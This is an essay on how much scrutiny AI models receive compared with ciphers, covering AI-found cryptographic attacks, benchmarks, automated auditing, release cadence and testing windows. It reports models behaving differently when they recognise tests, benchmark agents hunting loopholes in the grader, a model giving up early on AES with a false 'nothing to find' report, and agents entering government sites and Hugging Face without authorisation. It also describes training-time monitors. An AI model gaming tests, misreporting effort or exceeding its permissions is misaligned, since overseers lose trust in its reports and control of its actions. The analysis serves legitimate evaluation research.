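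If the expert says too little about *R*, good evidence can increase the doubt. In one example, ten products with clean records raise it from 5% to 5.7%. A clean record could mean that the process makes perfect programs, or that it makes programs whose flaws the tests do not catch. If nothing rules out the second kind of process, the most pessimistic reading of each new success is that it favours that kind. The doubt falls only when the expert states a low enough upper limit on *R*. With a limit just under 1%, 50 clean products cut the doubt to 0.05%. With a limit just under 10%, ten clean products raise it slightly.

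Short windows make *R* large. In the quarterly example, about 10% of releases are breakable and survive their three months, compared with 1% if each had 36 months. Even if 11% of releases are breakable, there is about a 90% chance that twelve in a row will each go three months without a published break. A flawless process would always produce that record, so a long run of briefly tested models is weak evidence about the method that produced them. If each of the twelve had 36 months, the flawed process would produce a clean record only 28% of the time.

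### How similar the products must be

All of this requires the earlier products and the new one to be independent draws from the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues find that believable for a company with a product line, where the same team uses identical methods under similar budgets and deadlines, so only chance makes one product better than another. They are more doubtful about looser groupings, such as all programs written to a certain standard, because a little more investigation might reveal systematic differences. The choice of earlier products may also be biased if successful ones are easier to find, and few companies have close to 50 comparable products.

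An AI developer would have trouble meeting this condition if it changed its training method, data or team between releases. The same changes that are meant to make a new model better also make it a draw from a different distribution.

Related work needs only the weaker assumption that the new situation is probably no worse than the old. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a 2020 result of this kind, which covers both a replacement for an older system and an old system in a new environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and must now operate in summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, since it has fewer adverse conditions. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure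 can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the winter record raises confidence in it from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much confidence the old evidence can provide.

The car stays the same in that example, and the extension to software updates is still future work. For AI models, the hard part would be justifying the 90%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors and found that misconduct had become rarer in five and more common in four.

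### Where the models break down for AI

Bernstein's *p*(*M*) counts only published breaks, and people who find a way to misuse an AI model may prefer to keep it to themselves, as the makers of Flame did with MD5. Suppose that for each of the ten late breaks in his example there was also an unpublished one. Then 20 of the 900 survivors are breakable and the risk is 2.2%, double the figure based on published breaks alone. The true multiplier could be much larger, and a longer public record does not reveal it.

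The models also treat a break as a single event, while security often wears away gradually. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, describes a 2010 lattice design whose proposers thought that breaking it would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many papers each reduced that figure a little, and later designers moved to much larger lattices. In *p*(*M*), such reductions don't count as a break until together they make the cost of an attack fall below a threshold, such as the cost of breaking AES. Testers of an AI model would need an equally definite threshold to say whether it had survived.

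A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. A cipher computes the same function for a cryptanalyst as for a bank, but a model's output depends on everything in its input, including anything that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Sun and colleagues give an extreme example that requires no intent to deceive. An updated analyst could pass the benchmark perfectly by copying the correct decisions on every stored test case, yet give a false positive on all other data where the right answer is negative. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, tests that a model can recognise put no upper limit on *R*, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

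Finally, *p*(*M*) counts months and doesn't account for effort, which seems to have differed greatly between DES and the AES finalists. Bernstein suggests that an attack might take years to appear because it needs a long chain of ideas, each building on the one before, or because there are too few experts for the number of designs. He thinks the shortage of experts is the simpler explanation. If the shortage is the cause, ten times as many capable attackers might do in three months what now takes thirty. Adding attackers would shorten the wait much less if the attack depends on a long chain of ideas.

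## What AI cryptanalysis shows about time and effort

An attack on a cipher might take years to appear because it requires a long chain of ideas, which Bernstein calls latency, or because there are too few experts, which he calls throughput. Competitions might not ease the shortage of experts, because they attract cryptanalysts but also bring in designs that would not otherwise exist. Bernstein thinks it far from clear that an entry gets more analysis per year than a design outside a competition. He also does not know whether gathering everyone around one topic leads to breakthroughs or just to duplicated work.

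If the main limit on scrutiny is how quickly skilled work gets done, a cipher's years of scrutiny mostly reflect how much skilled work was done. A model in use for a few months could then in principle receive as much scrutiny as a cipher, provided testers could fit enough work into those months. Nobody could try compressing the work this way on ciphers while it depended on a small number of specialists. In 2026, AI companies and academics began using language models to analyze designs with long public records.

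### An attack on HAWK in 60 hours

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering for additional standards. To recover the secret key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST had evaluated HAWK for over a year when it named it one of 14 second-round candidates in October 2024, according to Moody's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024). NIST spent another 18 months on evaluation before moving HAWK and eight others to a third round in May 2026, according to *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

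The following month, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about an attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how one of the company's researchers developed it with Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave Claude project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

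The attack builds on a paper by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles. They showed that an attacker who found a certain extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice could recover the key by solving a problem in a lattice with about half as many dimensions, but they did not find such a symmetry. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

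For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code recovers a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Breaking the two versions meant for real use is still impractical. Anthropic's estimates for them, in elementary logic operations, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the parameters, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

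The attack seems to have gone unfound mostly because nobody had searched thoroughly enough. Specialists already had the mathematical tools, and Mythos found the missing step once somebody paid for a thorough search. But van Gent and Pulles had supplied the previous step, and we do not know whether Mythos would have found the attack without their work. HAWK is also a favourable case, since Anthropic calls this attack and its AES result the strongest it had found. We cannot tell from one success how often a $100,000 search would find a break.

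### Seven rounds of AES

Similar spending produced a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a far better-studied target. AES-128 has ten rounds, and cryptanalysts have long practised on a version with seven. The best attacks on that version work forwards from the input and backwards from the output, and use an enormous stored table to find where the two halves meet. At one stage, earlier attackers had to try 256 possible values. Mythos devised a fingerprint, labelled the "Möbius Bridge", that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further optimisations the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones.

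The 800-fold speedup is small compared with the work that remains. Since 800 is less than 2¹⁰, it lowers the exponent of the running time by less than ten. The attacker still needs the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages they choose, all under one key, and the attack does not work on the full ten rounds.

Anthropic's preliminary results on other ciphers are more uneven. The best attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices, had needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos found an attack that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Against SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20, both heavily studied, it improved on earlier attacks by less than a factor of ten. If a shortage of experts explains most late attacks, the largest gains should come where people had looked least, and these cases roughly fit. Poseidon, a much younger hash function, does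 not fit, because Mythos gained less than a factor of ten there too.

The model's early runs on AES ended with a report that there was nothing to find, on the grounds that AES was the most-studied block cipher in existence. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas and to stop switching to easier targets. This matters for judging machine effort in general, because anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failed attack when the model had not really attempted one.

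Mythos developed the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Nobody can run the full attack, which needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages, so Anthropic ran a complete version only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and projected the full attack's requirements from measurements of its separate parts. The HAWK attack is easier to check because anyone with a large server can generate a fresh key and see whether the program recovers it.

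### A fixed list of targets

Researchers choose a benchmark's targets in advance, so readers learn about failures as well as successes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 designs, mostly entries in four NIST contests. Tier 1 holds 49 designs with a published practical attack. Tier 2 holds the other 142, for which the researchers found no such attack, except for a few whose known attacks run too slowly for Tier 1. The researchers tested models on the Tier 2 designs at full strength and at three levels of weakening.

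An AI agent gets a cipher design's source code and has to write a program that breaks the design. The benchmark then runs the program against fresh secrets held on a separate system. On tasks where a random guess would be right half the time, the program has to succeed in at least 17 of 20 rounds, and guessing would reach that score about 0.1% of the time. Fluri and colleagues gave each model two attempts per task and counted the task as solved if either attempt succeeded.

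| Share of designs broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

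The Tier 1 scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the models may have read the published attacks during training. As a control, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. Several models recovered AIMer's secret under some conditions, but none reproduced the stronger of the two published methods.

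The five models together broke 14 designs at full strength, but ten of those breaks relied on programming errors in the sample code and two on gaps in the written specification. Only the other two relied on real design flaws, both apparently unknown before.

One of the two was SpoC, an entry in the lightweight contest. It normally scrambles its internal state before use, but one version skips that step when there is no message or accompanying data. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that, in that case, two well-chosen requests reveal the whole key. The other was KINDI, a post-quantum entry whose designers had left out a standard safeguard because of an incorrect proof that it was unnecessary.

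Entries to those contests were due in 2019 and 2017, so both flawed designs had been public for years. Finding the SpoC flaw required someone to ask what happens when the message is empty, not to follow a long chain of ideas. It seems that nobody with the right skills had spent enough time on SpoC to ask that question.

No model broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE, although human cryptanalysts had broken all three. Fluri and colleagues found that the models could identify these attacks more easily than turn them into working programs within the time limit. The benchmark cannot show whether a model would have invented the attack on SIKE, because the idea had already been published.

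Some of this work is now very cheap. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) obtained 13 practical results on weakened versions of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3, and on hash functions built from AES. Running the language models cost under $1,000, not counting the computers that carried out the attacks. One result solved a public challenge that had stood for 15 years by finding two different messages with the same fingerprint under six rounds of Keccak, a pair that anyone can check in milliseconds.

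### The November and December findings

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that could solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps it needs grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, that is 2⁶⁴ steps at *n* = 256 and 2⁸¹ at *n* = 512. An exponential attack that also took 2⁶⁴ steps at *n* = 256 would take 2¹²⁸ at *n* = 512. Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

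In practice, however, the constants matter. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether it will ever need less computation than existing attacks on the standards. It advises people to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to choose the highest security level practical for them.

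Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). NIST assessed the work and said it remained confident in its standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the agency is also reconsidering how long the older public-key designs will remain adequate and will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring them. This may bring forward the 2030 and 2035 dates for RSA.

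The more alarming discoveries remain secret. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose an immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

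Neither company named an algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the wording of the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian notes that Schneier has heard the same about one such curve, P-256, from a source he considers reliable. If they are right, this is the most important case, because cryptographers had studied elliptic curves for decades and the world had come to depend on them. So far, only a small group can check the claim.

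### What a clean record is worth now

These cases make a long record of failed human attacks weaker evidence of security than it seemed, because the record always depended on who was attacking and how much time they had. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that the standard definitions of security already cover an attacker with AI. AI does change how confident we should be that the underlying problems are hard. In Bernstein's formula, flaws that surface after seven or nine years, as in SpoC and KINDI, raise *p*(∞), the share of designs that someone will eventually break. A long record still has some value, since the full AES has withstood everything published so far, including the machine effort against it.

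The attacks did not need years, but the cases do not cleanly separate latency from throughput. A language model both provides more workers and completes each successive step faster. Three days of continuous work led to the Möbius Bridge, and a person might have needed months for the same sequence of attempts.

A short period of machine effort may therefore be worth much more than its length suggests. In the example based on Bernstein's invented numbers, a design that had gone three months without a break still had a 10.3% chance of being breakable. Suppose a machine search then finds nothing, and that it would have found a flaw, if there was one, with probability *d*. If *b* is the chance before the search, the chance afterwards is

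*b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*).

| Chance that the search finds an existing flaw (*d*) | Remaining chance that the design is breakable |
|---|---|
| No search | 10.3% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

In that example, a search that catches nine flaws in ten would reduce the risk to 1.1%, as much as 33 more months of human study would.

The remaining risk then depends on *d*, which is hard to measure. Mythos 5 broke 86% of the Tier 1 designs, and using that figure for *d* gives a remaining risk of 1.6%. But people had already found the Tier 1 flaws, so these may be easier to find than the flaws people have missed, which are the ones that matter. The value of *d* also depends on how hard the operators pushed the model, as the early AES runs showed. Liu and colleagues likewise describe models in general as tending to give up on a route that earlier papers call blocked.

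Valsorda applies this reasoning to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He argues that the labs are evidently attacking both, and that we should be more confident in them if the best the labs can find is a purely theoretical result. CIRG reasons similarly about unstructured lattices, where Anthropic found no better attack and proved some results that support their security. But outsiders can't quantify either conclusion without knowing how hard the labs tried, and CIRG has asked the labs to share what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

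They may get less information instead. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. If the strongest attackers stop publishing, the absence of a published break will be weaker evidence that a cipher is secure, however much machine effort has gone into looking for one.

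### Auditing AI models by machine

An automated auditor, an AI system that searches another model for faults, could in principle do years' worth of scrutiny in weeks. For some faults, the comparison with ciphers is close. A program can check whether a model revealed a password it was supposed to protect, or whether an agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone. The auditor can then report the exact input that caused the fault, and others can rerun it, much as they would rerun a key recovery.

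Many of the claims people care about most are harder to check. For example, testers can claim with about 95% confidence that a model deceives its users in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 if they run 30,000 independent conversations and find no deception. Machines can produce that many conversations quickly, but something has to judge them. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations will raise about 300 false alarms, and a person needs 50 hours to review them at ten minutes each. If the grader also misses half of the real cases, the testers need 60,000 conversations and the person needs 100 hours.

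That volume is manageable, so it is not the main obstacle. CryptanalysisBench has a precise rule for whether an attack has won, but people can disagree about whether a misleading answer was deception or a mistake, and rereading it may not settle the matter. The 95% figure also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, so it is little evidence of how a model that can recognise tests behaves outside them.

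Automated auditors can also make mistakes that a strict test would catch. When the models in CryptanalysisBench concluded that a full-strength design was secure, most of them spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test system. GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of scripted sessions in one such attempt. The loopholes did not exist, and the benchmark accepted only programs that won against fresh secrets. An auditor reporting on another model's conduct faces no comparable check and could fill its report with plausible faults that do not exist. As with the AES attack, people might then spend longer checking the findings than the machine spent producing them.

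Researchers can at least estimate *d* for such an auditor by deliberately training faults into a model and counting how many the auditor finds. The estimate would have the same weakness as the Tier 1 scores, because a fault that someone knows how to plant may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Finding some faults will take time however many auditors a developer runs. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked on one project for a month, a thousand auditors working in parallel still need about a month to see it, unless they can fake the earlier weeks convincingly. The same is true of faults that depend on how people change their behaviour after using a model for a while. Machine effort can make a short evaluation much more productive, but it cannot reveal behaviour that takes longer than the evaluation to develop.

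## How long models last and how long testers have

Behaviour that takes months to develop can still be discovered after a model's release if the model stays available and people keep studying it. But people's attention moves to the model's successor when it comes out, and the developer later ends access to the old model. For the leading models, the successor now usually comes out within two or three months of the old model's release, and access usually ends after a year or more.

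### Release and retirement dates

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement date of each withdrawn Claude model, and OpenAI keeps a similar list of upcoming shutdowns. The volunteer-run site endoflife.date, which tracks how long software stays in service, also lists release dates. In the tables below, each model's successor is in the next row. Retirement means the end of ordinary access through the company's own API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to a model.

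The first table follows Anthropic's main model up to 2023 and its Opus tier since then.

| Claude model | Release | Days until successor | Retirement | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14 March 2023 | 119 | 6 November 2024 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 11 July 2023 | 133 | 21 July 2025 | 24 |
| 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 104 | 21 July 2025 | 20 |
| Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 444 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
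| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 111 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 | Due 22 January 2027 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 | No date set | |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 | No date set | |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 57 | No date set | |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 60 | No date set | |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Still the latest | No date set | |

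The second table covers OpenAI's numbered GPT models, using release dates from endoflife.date. It leaves out previews, the separate "o" series, and versions made only for chat or coding, so GPT-5.3 does not appear. OpenAI now sells each generation in several tiers, such as Astra and Sol, and the table dates each generation from the first tier to reach the API.

| OpenAI model | Release | Days until successor | Retirement | Months in service |
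|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 237 | 23 October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 189 | 23 October 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 336 | Due 14 January 2027 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 115 | Due 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 97 | Due 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 29 | Due 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 | No date set | |
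| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 49 | No date set | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77 | No date set | |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 56 | No date set | |
| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | 26 | No date set | |
| GPT-6.1 | 29 September 2026 | 49 | No date set | |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | Still the latest | No date set | |

The median interval between releases is 75 days for Anthropic and about 80 for OpenAI. For successors released in 2026, the medians are 60 and about 53 days.

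These figures depend on which models count as one line. Anthropic released three versions of its smaller Sonnet model during the 444-day interval after Opus 3. OpenAI's 26-day interval is between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which belong to different tiers. The next Astra model took 75 days to arrive. Anthropic's Fable line, which began in June 2026, has had intervals of 84 and 69 days.

Models stay in service several times longer than these intervals. GPT-4 had a successor within eight months but stayed in the API for 43 months. People can still use and study a model after it has been replaced. By December 2026, four of the models that CryptanalysisBench tested (Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) had newer versions but were still in service.

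Service lives seem to be getting shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their 2023 models for 20 months or more, while the models released since August 2025 with a retirement date have service lives of 12 to 17 months. That range is biased downwards because the recent models that already have dates are the ones being retired early. OpenAI had announced no date for GPT-5.2 by late November 2026, and it promises six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement, so GPT-5.2 should last at least 17 months. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice, but the earliest retirement dates it gives for its current Opus models all fall a year after release.

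A company can also withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and keep it in the API, where it remains available for another eleven months. OpenAI had previously withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying customers said they needed more time to switch. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host.

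### Why the published counts disagree

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted 13 major releases from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI between early 2023 and June 2026, or one every three to four months for each company. Google had eight, Meta seven and the Chinese company DeepSeek five. By the end of the period, the rate had risen to six a year for Anthropic and five for OpenAI.

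endoflife.date lists 28 Claude models for the same period, more than twice as many. SwiftAlerts counted only flagship models and major version changes, while endoflife.date includes every size and small update. It also lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately, although they have the same weights. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that reasonable people would draw the line differently.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives a much shorter interval in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026). He counted two new models every three days, or about 20 a month, since November 2025. In the same data, the median gap between large improvements in the best available model was about three and a half months, where a large improvement is a rise of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. Both intervals can be right because the shorter one counts every release from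 all the major developers.

For someone studying a single model, the useful figure is the time between releases in that model's line. An outside organisation that tests models from every developer has to keep up with something closer to the industry-wide release rate. If each of 20 models a month took one team three weeks, testers would need about 14 teams working without a break. Many of the 20 are small or minor variants that hardly need a full evaluation, but someone has to look at each one long enough to decide that.

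None of these counts separates new base models from further post-training of old ones. The two companies' retirement pages don't list which releases share a base model, so outsiders mostly have to guess from the dates. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol. Pre-training takes weeks or months, so OpenAI cannot have started and finished a new base model in that time. It probably either trained the same base further or developed two models side by side. If several releases share a base model, base models last longer than the tables indicate.

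### How long outside testers get

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's upcoming model, o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is a fair answer for the faults such tests can find, but there may have been no test for a capability that people needed two months to notice.

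METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had longer with o3 than the testers in that report. It said it received early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini about three weeks before their release, and cautioned that it had done the work in a relatively short time. Three weeks is about 15 working days, and a European guideline recommends 20. The early checkpoints may also have differed from the released versions.

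The gap between o3 and a cipher is larger in scrutiny than in service. AES was under review for 41 months, from the submission deadline to the published standard, about 60 times as long as METR had to test o3. DES was in service for 28 years, about 17 times as long as the 20 months o3 will have spent in the API when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026.

A short-lived model may need less study, but o3 had less than AES, DES or GPT-4 even in proportion to its time in service. METR had three weeks to test o3, about 3.5% of the model's time in service. The proportion is about 10% for DES, about 14% for AES so far, and about 14% for GPT-4, which had six months of testing and 43 months of service. These comparisons are rough because they set one evaluator's testing period against a public contest, but they suggest that newer models' shorter lives do not fully explain their shorter testing.

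Governments can sometimes examine a model before the public does. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which federal agencies could access top models up to 30 days before release, though a participating developer could allow much less time. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that in practice the government has gone beyond a voluntary scheme. It notes that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

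A staged release of this kind gives people with early access more time to evaluate the model, and lets them see how it behaves in real work while fewer people are exposed to its faults. It does less for public scrutiny, because government testers may have good reasons to keep their findings secret, and customers with early access are not necessarily looking for faults.

Government intervention can also shorten the time outsiders have to test a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later under the US export-control directive. The company restored access on 1 July and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5 was the newest version for 84 days, and people outside the company could use it for about 65 of them.

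### What the delays of 2026 were for

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed work for safety reasons. They used most of the extra time for internal work, though delaying a release could also give outsiders more time to test the model.

OpenAI's first hold concerned an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its internal safety policy. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

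Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

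OpenAI spent the pause mainly working on its own research systems. Engineers isolated programs that run model-written code, cut risky work off from the internet and extended the automated monitoring of models in training. The monitors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. If those systems flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. These measures make training safer but give outsiders no new information about the finished model.

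GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI gave no duration for the outside tests it had promised. If the tests began after the announcement, they lasted at most 27 days before release.

The second hold came on 28 September, when OpenAI postponed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.

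GPT-6.1 Astra never appeared in the list of API releases, but GPT-6.2 Astra appeared there 50 days after the postponement. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight of how the company makes such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. Fifty days is enough time to retrain a model and repeat those tests, but an outsider would need different tests, and time to run them, to find out whether the underlying tendency had gone.

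The hold indirectly gave outside researchers more time to study GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and remained the newest Astra model for 75 days, before attention moved on. It did not give them extra time with the model OpenAI was worried about.

Anthropic announced two separate steps on 30 November, which news reports sometimes conflated. It had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains the company's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. The models already on sale remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

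Only the release pause could lengthen an evaluation window. Outsiders can test a finished model while Anthropic holds it back, if the company gives them access, but nobody can test a model whose training has not begun. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to protect its weights from theft and to improve its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, many from the teams that build its models. Anthropic may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

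Six weeks is very short by the standards of a cryptographic contest, but Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). NIST could extend a deadline without giving any entrant an advantage, whereas a company that waits alone may lose ground to its competitors. It is therefore hard to expect any one developer to voluntarily extend its evaluation window from weeks to years.

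One of Anthropic's measures gives outsiders more time to test its models. Independent evaluators have begun work at the company with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who stay from one model to the next do not have to start again at each release, and they may see a model well before the public does. Their findings will add to the public record only if they can publish them.

### Use before release

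Testing that ends on a model's release date may end too late, because developers use models internally before releasing them. In August, OpenAI counted internal deployments of frontier models among its riskiest activities, since they can combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems. But it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which a model could use tools.

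OpenAI agents had already attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI responded by suspending work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet. Internal use can also have large effects when a model does what its developer wants. Tests of unreleased models, which the public could not examine, uncovered the cryptographic weaknesses that US agencies announced on 2 December.

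For models like these, the deadline for testing is the first internal use that could do serious harm. Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. Even with that wait, the first tests require running the model inside the company. OpenAI's August controls therefore isolate the test environment as well as restricting ordinary use.

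### Models that anyone can keep

When a company retires a model that runs only on its own computers, outside study of it usually stops. Anthropic acknowledges that its policy of retiring models ends researchers' access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that paying Claude subscribers could keep using it after its retirement, and that others could request API access. Outsiders can no longer rerun old experiments on most other retired models or check whether those models already had a newly discovered fault.

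Downloadable weights remove that limit. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and anyone with a copy could still run them in 2035, even if OpenAI stopped offering them. Years of attacks can therefore accumulate on the same weights, as they can on a published cipher. Researchers can also inspect and alter the model's internals, which is rarely possible through an API.

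Downloadable models, however, tend to trail the best closed ones. Tunguz found that the leading downloadable model averaged about 48% of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index in the three months from November 2025, and about 71% in the three months to the end of May 2026. In its best week, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 80%. The gap narrowed quickly, but the models that outsiders can study longest may still lack faults that emerge only with the most advanced abilities.

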